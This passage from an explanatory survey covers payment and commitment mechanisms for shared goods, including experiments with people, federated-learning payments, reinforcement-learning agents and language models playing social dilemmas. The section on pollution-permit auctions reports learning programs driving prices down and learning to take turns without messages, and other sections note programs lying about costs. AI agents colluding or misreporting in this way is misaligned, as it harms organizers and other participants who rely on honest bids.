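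The farms overcorrect because nothing dampens their adjustments. If the total is one hour too high, each of the three farms cuts one hour, and next month the total is two hours too low. The error doubles in size every month.

Later rules by Taesung Kim (1993) and Chen (2002) have members predict the total as well as make a request. With p_i for member i's prediction, member i pays

[ c/n − a Σ_{j≠i} m_j + (a/n) Σ_{j≠i} p_j ] × y + ½ (p_i − y)² + (b/2) Σ_{j≠i} (p_j − y)².

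The bracket is the member's personal price, which they can't affect. The other two terms are penalties for inaccurate predictions. Kim's rule sets a = 1 and b = 0. Chen's rule uses larger values, which can make the game supermodular.

Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker (2012) tested all three rules in *Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms*. Nine groups of three students used each rule for 40 rounds. The efficient amount was 9 units, which gave the group a surplus of 243. For Chen's rule, the experimenters set a = 21 and b = 8. The table gives averages for the last 20 rounds.

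| Rule | Share of possible surplus from the good | Gap between payments and cost | Average distance from Lindahl payment | Times a member would have been better off without the good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 26% | 0 | 97 | 29% |
| Kim | 77% | 48 | 30 | 5% |
| Chen | 78% | 971 | 408 | 40% |

Requests came closest to equilibrium under Chen's rule, as theory predicts. But the average gap between what members paid and what the good cost was four times the largest possible surplus. An outsider would have had to cover the deficits, and members would have lost far more than the good was worth whenever payments exceeded its cost.

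This follows from the formula. Suppose one member of a group at equilibrium asks for one unit too many. Under Chen's rule, the hourly price that each of the other two pays falls by 21, and the group falls 394.50 short of the cost. Under Kim's rule, each price falls by 1, and the shortfall is 18.50. The features that push members back to equilibrium also make every mistake expensive. Van Essen and colleagues later tried Chen's rule with a = 9 and b = 3, the smallest numbers that keep the game supermodular. The gap still exceeded the largest possible surplus 68% of the time, and the amounts were further from the efficient level.

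Kim's rule did best overall, although it was less successful than it appears in the table. If the 48 counts as a cost, the groups kept about 139 of the possible 243, or 57%. The amounts were still about three units from the efficient nine, and the requests stopped getting closer to equilibrium in the last ten rounds. The surplus was still fairly high because a moderate error in the amount reduces it only a little.

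In both experiments, values stayed the same, and groups still took ten or twenty rounds to settle, if they settled at all. If the farms' values change every month, the farms will spend most of their time away from equilibrium, so a rule that balances its budget only in equilibrium is a poor choice for them.

Paul Healy and Laurent Mathevet designed contractive mechanisms to make convergence more certain. In these mechanisms, a change in the others' messages always shifts a member's best response by a smaller amount. The Groves–Ledyard rule with k = 6 is contractive for the three farms, because a farm raises its request by only 0.4 if both neighbours raise theirs by 1. Differences from the only equilibrium then shrink every round until the group reaches it. According to *Distributed Mechanism Design with Learning Guarantees* (Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2018), play in contractive mechanisms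 converges under a whole class of learning rules, including responding to the last round, to an average of several rounds or to the entire history. A supermodular game guarantees less, since play may end up anywhere between its lowest and highest equilibrium.

Sinha and Anastasopoulos also design contractive rules for members who see only their neighbours' messages in a network. Each member keeps estimates of what everyone else wants and pays for inaccurate ones, so information passes from neighbour to neighbour. The budget balances in equilibrium, but the organizer must know upper and lower limits on how fast values fall. The evidence for rapid convergence comes from computer simulations, not experiments with people.

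### Promises that depend on other members' promises

A group can avoid side payments by letting members make their contributions conditional on what others give. Many people already behave this way, as the conditional cooperators in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment did. But in an ordinary public goods game, members learn what the others gave only after they have contributed.

*The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods* (Reischmann, 2015) lets members first state their conditions for contributing. In the simplest version, each member contributes either 1 or nothing, and names the smallest number of contributors, including themselves, that would make them willing to join. The organizer then finds the largest group of contributors that satisfies all its members' conditions. The pledge rules for a fixed cost also refund everyone if pledges fall below a threshold,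 but the organizer has to choose that threshold. Here the members' conditions set it, and it can change from round to round.

Suppose there are five members, and each contribution returns 0.4 to everyone. Without contributions, everyone keeps 1. Three contributors earn 1.2 each, but two would earn only 0.8, so no one should agree to contribute with fewer than three. Suppose four members contribute and earn 1.6 each. If three of them say that three contributors would be enough, the fourth can drop out and earn 2.2, leaving the other three with 1.2. Reischmann calls a message that allows this "exploitable". If all four insist on four contributors, anyone who leaves ends the arrangement and falls back to 1, so all four stay.

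Reischmann assumes that members choose messages that do at least as well as their current one and aren't exploitable. A group that learns this way settles on a Pareto optimal outcome, meaning that no change could help one member without hurting another. In the example, if three of the five members insist on full participation, the other two can promise to contribute unconditionally without anyone gaining by leaving.

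Pareto optimality is weaker than efficiency, the goal of payment rules. In the example, the group may settle on three, four or five contributors. With three, the five members earn 8 in total, compared with 10 if everybody contributes. The two who hold out while the others reach an agreement earn the most, 2.2 each, and would earn only 2 each if they both joined. The three contributors can't pay them to join because the rule has no side payments.

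### Why each member makes two promises

When contributions can vary in size, a group can get stuck at a low level of giving if each member makes only a single conditional promise. Suppose three farms contribute to a canal fund, and each unit returns 0.5 to every farm. They have agreed to give 4 each, so each gains 2, but each would gain 3 if they all gave 6. If one farm changes its promise to "I will give 6 if the others give at least 12 in total" while its neighbours still offer 4 each, its condition fails. Its neighbours' conditions then fail too and nobody gives anything, so no farm wants to be the first to raise its offer.

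A farm that can make two promises can keep its old offer, "4 if the others give 8", and add a new one, "6 if the others give 12". The group stays at 4 each if only one farm adds the second promise, but it can move to 6 each if all three do.

Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos tested this version in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (2022). When members knew each other's values, almost 80% of outcomes were Pareto optimal, and contributions were significantly higher than under plain voluntary giving. When values were private, contributions were fairly high and didn't decline, but plain voluntary giving did equally well. Earlier experiments with all-or-nothing contributions had found that the mechanism outperformed voluntary giving in both settings. The result with private values matters most, because a group that knows everyone's values has simpler options.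 Groups that could make only one promise contributed less in the early rounds but caught up later, so the second promise seems to speed up agreement more than it changes the final outcome.

*Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026) extends the rule to a much wider class of problems. The extended rule requires only that some other outcome would be better than the equilibrium the group is stuck in for everyone who cares about what the others do, and that a larger contribution never hurts anyone else. A contribution can have several parts. In a climate treaty, for example, a country might offer to cut emissions, pay into an adaptation fund and ban deforestation if the others' totals reach certain levels.

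In each round, the organizer takes these steps:

1. List every outcome that satisfies at least one of each member's two promises.
2. Pick one of these outcomes at random, or keep the original equilibrium if there are none.
3. Rewrite both of each member's promises to match the chosen outcome, and show everyone these rewritten promises.

If the farms reach 6 each, for example, all their promises become "6 if the others give 12". Any farm that then offers less risks sending the whole group's contributions back to zero. The farms can still change their promises in the next round, so the rewriting adds no new commitment.

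Oechssler proves that a group whose members learn in a certain way ends up at a Pareto optimal outcome. Once the group has improved on the original equilibrium for everyone who cares, it can't slip back, because no member will accept a change that could leave them worse off. As long as a further improvement exists, there is some chance that all members will propose it as their second promise in the same round. Because the number of possible outcomes is finite, this must eventually happen.

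The proof depends on members believing that the others will keep their rewritten promises next round, although they know that the organizer may have altered them. Oechssler calls this assumption crucial and defends it on the grounds that members see no other information about each other's plans. The proof also requires each member to be cautious enough never to make an exploitable offer. Convergence may take a long time, since members who don't know each other's values have to propose compatible improvements in the same round. Oechssler acknowledges this possible delay and suggests that, when contributions are single amounts, the organizer should always pick the feasible outcome with the largest total.

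According to Oechssler, a 2025 experiment by Marco Casari, Jose Ordaz Cuevas and Alessandro Tavoni found that the rule works in groups as large as 15, even though coordinating should get harder as groups grow. Georg Weizsäcker and Oechssler also used a variant to raise money for Ukraine. Each person promised to give a certain number of euros if at least that many people promised at least as much. For instance, if 100 people promise 100 euros or more, the campaign can collect 10,000 euros. The campaign raised more than 60,000 euros, but it had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the conditions added.

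The conditional rule lets members stay out, since anyone can promise nothing, and it has no budget to balance. But it requires that members can't break a promise once the others have met its conditions. To enforce promises, Oechssler suggests national laws for countries and refundable deposits or contracts for smaller groups. Farms without any of these would have to rely on the threat of ending cooperation, as with any other payment they can't enforce.

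## Payments among learning programs

Computer programs can take part in these payment rules in place of the members. A farm could let a program decide how much water to ask for, and companies could let programs bargain over shared data or electricity. The proofs behind the pivot payment assume exact values and an exact search for the best decision, but programs usually have to estimate the values and can't always finish the search.

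### When the calculation is only approximate

The organizer has to calculate the efficient decision and then, for each member, the highest total value the others could have had without that member. An error in either calculation can make lying profitable.

The larger pump costs 12 an hour and should run for six hours, for a surplus of 54. If the organizer's search starts at zero and stops after covering five sixths of the distance to the best answer, honest reports lead it to stop at five hours, and the surplus is 52.5. Under a Groves payment, each farm's payoff is the group's surplus minus an amount it can't affect. If farm 1 adds 3.6 to the value it reports for every hour, the search stops at six hours, so the farm gains 1.5. If all three farms do the same, the pump runs for eight hours and the surplus falls to 48.

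If the search always comes within ε of the best total, a member can gain at most ε by lying, because honesty already brings it within ε of its best possible payoff.

An error in the second calculation doesn't affect honesty if the member can't influence it. But an organizer who has to learn from experience what the others would get without a member can only use results that the member influenced. Suppose the organizer uses the other two farms' average surplus over the past twelve months. A low farm with two high neighbours claims a huge loss and blocks a repair worth 20 to the neighbours. The farm avoids a loss of 6 but is 20 worse off in money this month. The average is then 1.67 lower in each of the next twelve months, so the farm gets the 20 back. It therefore gains from the lie unless it discounts the future heavily.

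### Buying data for a shared model

Federated learning lets several owners train one model without handing over their data. *A VCG-based Fair Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Cong, Yu and colleagues, 2020) applies the pivot payment to it. Each owner reports the quality of its data and its cost of supplying the data. A server accepts the amount of data from each owner that maximizes the surplus, which is revenue minus reported costs. It then pays each owner its reported cost plus the amount its data add to the surplus.

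Suppose three clinics can each supply data at a cost of 5, and the model earns 60 with one clinic's data, 90 with two and 105 with three. The surplus after costs is 90 with all three clinics and 80 with any two, so each clinic receives its cost of 5 plus the 10 it adds to the surplus, for a total of 15. The server pays out 45 and keeps 60. If the model needs data from all three clinics to work, each clinic adds the whole surplus of 90 and receives 95, so the server owes 285 but has revenue of only 105.

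The server can avoid this deficit if it knows enough about the clinics beforehand. Suppose it knows that each has usable data and a cost between 4 and 6. A clinic with a cost of 6 would still add 89, so the server can charge every clinic a fee of 89, which leaves each with a net payment of 6. Cong and colleagues prove that such fees can prevent deficits and keep every owner willing to join if and only if the owners' gaps total no more than the surplus. An owner's gap is the difference between what it adds and what it would add with the worst data and highest cost the server thinks possible. In this example, the gaps total 3. But if the server can't rule out that a clinic has no usable data, it can't charge the fee, and the deficit returns.

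When the condition fails, a neural network sets the fees to keep unfairness, owners' losses and deficits small. A badly trained network may leave an owner worse off for joining, but it doesn't give the owner a reason to lie about its cost, because the fee doesn't depend on the cost it reports. The truthfulness proof relies on two questionable assumptions, that owners can't overstate the quality of their data and that the server knows what the model would earn with any combination of data. In practice, the server would have to estimate those earnings or train a separate model without each owner's data.

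In *Optimal Procurement Auction for Cooperative Production of Virtual Products*, Cong, Weng and colleagues (2020) let owners keep their capacity private as well, and fine any owner who fails to deliver what it promised. To fund the payments to owners, they charge users the model's full value, using Crémer and McLean's bets on correlated values. They report that these payments are truthful and efficient, keep every owner willing to join, and never exceed what users pay.

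Two of their assumptions can both hold only in a special case. The first is that pooled resources are worth at least as much as the separate contributions added together. The second is that a contribution is worth less when others contribute more, which implies that the pool is worth at most that sum if an empty pool is worth nothing. Both therefore hold only when the pool is worth exactly that sum, and the owners then create nothing extra by cooperating. The second assumption is enough on its own to prevent a deficit, as in the example where the clinics' data had diminishing returns.

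The survey *Intelligent Agents for Auction-based Federated Learning* (2024) calls for comparisons of both designs with other ways of sharing revenue, such as the Shapley value, which averages what a member adds over every order in which members could join. An organizer can also reward owners with data instead of money. A mechanism in *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) scores the data each participant submits and gives those with better scores access to more of the others' data. The paper proves that submitting honestly is then best and that participants gain by joining.

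### Reporting future values

A reinforcement learning program learns from rewards which actions to take. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) surveys ways to charge such programs for the harm they cause one another. In the paper's protocol, each program reports in every period what each possible joint action is worth to it, including the effect on its future rewards. The organizer chooses the action with the largest total reported value and charges pivot payments based on the reports.

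It matters whether the programs subtract the payments they expect to make later. In the survey's example, a factory makes one perishable item in each of two periods. Program A values one item at 100, program B at 80 and program C at 60, and C arrives only in the second period. A and B should get the items, in either order. Whichever goes second competes with C and pays 60.

| What programs report | Who goes first | A keeps | B keeps | Total payments |
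|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future rewards only | A | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Future rewards only | B | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Future rewards minus future payments | A or B | 40 | 20 | 120 |

If the programs report only future rewards, the two orders tie, and a random draw decides between them. By reporting 81 instead of 80 for going first, B wins the tie and raises its expected gain from 50 to 80. If the programs subtract later payments, going first also costs 60, and B gains nothing by lying. The two programs then keep 60 of the 180 they create, compared with 120 before. The dynamic pivot payment gives the same result here, because the others could create 140 without A and 160 without B.

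All the programs have to follow the same convention about whether to subtract expected payments from the values they report. In another of the survey's examples, two programs want a treasure that only one can reach, worth 100 to the first and 90 to the second. If the first subtracts the 90 it expects to pay and reports 10, while the second reports its full 90, the treasure goes to the second, even though the first values it more.

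Ng and colleagues prove that honest reporting is best for a program if the others are honest. The proof assumes that every program fully understands the environment. In practice, each program has to learn how the environment responds to its actions and what payments it will face. Errors in either lead to false reports, even from a program that intends to be honest. According to the survey, earlier work found truthfulness harder to achieve when members are still learning their own values.

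Alternatively, the organizer can do the learning. In one framework the survey describes, programs report their rewards as they go and the organizer learns how its decisions affect future rewards. It first tries out actions just to gather data, because it must later simulate what would have happened without each program. In every later episode, it estimates the best plan for the group and charges each program the estimated difference between the others' total reward without it and with it. If rewards and transitions follow a linear model, the total shortfall against the ideal pivot payment grows no faster than T^(2/3) over T episodes. Halving the bound on the average shortfall per episode therefore takes eight times as many episodes.

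The survey's balanced variant adapts the collusion-proof mechanism of Csóka, Liu and colleagues, which processes reports one at a time and guarantees each honest member an expected payoff. If the organizer's estimates are wrong, payments still add up to zero, but the guarantee can fail. Suppose the organizer thinks each farm is high nine months in ten, but the true odds are even. The farm that reports first then pays 0.65 when it is low and receives 0.07 when it is high, so honest reporting costs it an average of 0.29 a month instead of zero.

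Programs may also learn to keep payments low. Ng and colleagues simulated two refineries buying 15,000 pollution permits in five second-price auctions. The permits cost about $750 each when each refinery bid what the next batch would add to its profit. The price fell to about $100 when learning programs bid to maximize their own profit. This drop doesn't prove collusion, because separate second-price auctions aren't truthful for a bidder who will bid again. The price settled around $550 when each program also tried to reduce the other's profit, and fell to zero when the programs maximized joint profit. These last programs learned to take turns by watching each other's permit holdings, without exchanging messages.

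The survey's protocol also needs someone who can collect the payments. Ng and colleagues point out that, outside a platform built for the purpose, nothing would compel powerful programs to pay.

### Letting members do the calculation

Members who don't want to reveal all their values can find the best decision together through distributed optimisation. Each member repeatedly updates its own estimate of the best decision, using its private costs and its neighbours' messages, until the estimates agree. A member can still run the algorithm with a false cost function, and the others can hardly detect this.

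*A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks* (Zhong and Angeli, 2025) adds pivot payments to this process. The members run the algorithm once together, then once with each member left out in turn, so a group of 100 needs 101 runs. A central authority takes the median of the members' final estimates in each run, asks the members what the results would cost them, and calculates the payments. Honesty is approximately best, because a member can gain at most ε from a false cost function, and ε shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows.

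The separate runs create a new way to cheat, because a member can use one cost function in the joint run and another in the run without a neighbour. Suppose one farm is high and two are low, so that each low farm pays 4. If the high farm claims a net value of 1,000 only in the run without one of the low farms, that low farm's bill rises to 994. Zhong and Angeli prove that when members can do this, the only equilibria in which nobody randomizes are those where one member joins and decides alone while everyone else stays out.

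The remedy is to compare the messages each member sends in different runs. At each step, members also send the slope of their cost function at their current estimate. The authority checks whether a single convex function, meaning one whose slope never falls, could have produced all these slopes. If not, the member pays a penalty of more than 1, which exceeds any gain of ε because ε is below 1. Members can still inflate a neighbour's bill, but the check limits the amount enough that joining never leaves a member more than about ε worse off. The proof also assumes that members put their own payoff before hurting others and so avoid setting off the penalty.

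In a simulation with four electric cars sharing a charging schedule, each car did best when it used its true costs. Using different costs in different runs did not help, and a car that tried to harm the others lost more than they did. The results cover only lies that members choose before the algorithm starts. The proof does not cover a program that changes its lie after seeing its neighbours' messages, and a process with hundreds of steps gives a program many chances to do this.

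### Experiments with language models

Language models can read a description of a game and choose an action, so researchers can give them the same dilemmas as people. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and whoever names the lower one earns a bonus. The prompts told each model to maximize its own points. Each model played every combination of opponents three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total.

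Without any added arrangement, the models almost always chose the selfish action. The exception was the oldest, GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time, though it kept its money in about 80% of public goods games. The models were told to maximize points, which may explain much of this, so the experiment is better evidence of whether an arrangement works on self-interested players than of how models behave by default.

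Tewolde and colleagues then added one arrangement at a time. Players could meet again, with an 80% chance of another round, meet new partners whose recent history they could see, hand their choice to a mediator that followed a published plan, or sign a contract that made payments between players depend on their actions. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone acts selfishly and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which better-performing models gradually replace the others.

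| Arrangement | Six models equally common | After better models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partners again | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, recent history | 0.32 | – |
| New partners, longer chain of histories | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that every arrangement can sustain cooperation in a demanding form of equilibrium, except the one with only recent history, which can do so in a weaker form. Everyone acting selfishly also remains an equilibrium, so the differences in the table show which arrangements the models could use to cooperate. The two best arrangements bind the players to a commitment, which the farms would need a water board or court to enforce. Repeated play with the same partners needs no enforcer, and it reached almost full cooperation once better-performing models had spread.

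These contracts are negotiated payments for actions and don't reveal private values. The prompts gave every player's payoffs, and no player has to report what the shared good is worth. In the public goods game, a player who keeps its token gains 0.5 when the other two contribute, so a contract that makes it pay them 0.6 makes keeping the token unprofitable. The models also used contracts to bargain over shares. The two Gemini versions averaged 1.06 and 1.14, more than full cooperation alone would yield, while Claude averaged 0.56 because it was sometimes too generous.

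Payments can also serve as a training signal. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Contributes!*, have several language models work on a task in turn, each seeing what the previous one or all previous ones wrote. The last model's output is the group's answer. Each model's reward is

R_i = −ℓ_i + γ c_i²/B + (ρ/n) C − P (if C is below B),

where ℓ_i is the model's computing cost, c_i the score of its own contribution, C the score of the final answer and B the score the group needs. The numbers γ, ρ and P set the bonus for a good contribution, the shared reward and the penalty for failure.

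They prove that if these three numbers are large enough, the only subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every choice is best at every stage, is for all models to contribute and the group to succeed. But the proof assumes that every model's score is above zero, which rules out a model that does nothing. It also assumes that each improvement costs more than the one before, and that ρ/n exceeds the cost of the last improvement. With four models and a top marginal cost of 2, ρ must exceed 8. A one-point rise in the final score then pays each model more than 2, so the last model gains by improving its answer as far as it can, even without the bonus or the penalty. A large enough subsidy would have the same effect in an ordinary public goods game.

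The training program supplies the rewards, so the group has no budget to balance. An outside evaluator scores each contribution, so the models have no private values to report. In tests on programming, factual questions, school mathematics and language tasks, groups trained this way outperformed single models and other cooperation methods. Showing each model less of the earlier work sometimes gave better results.
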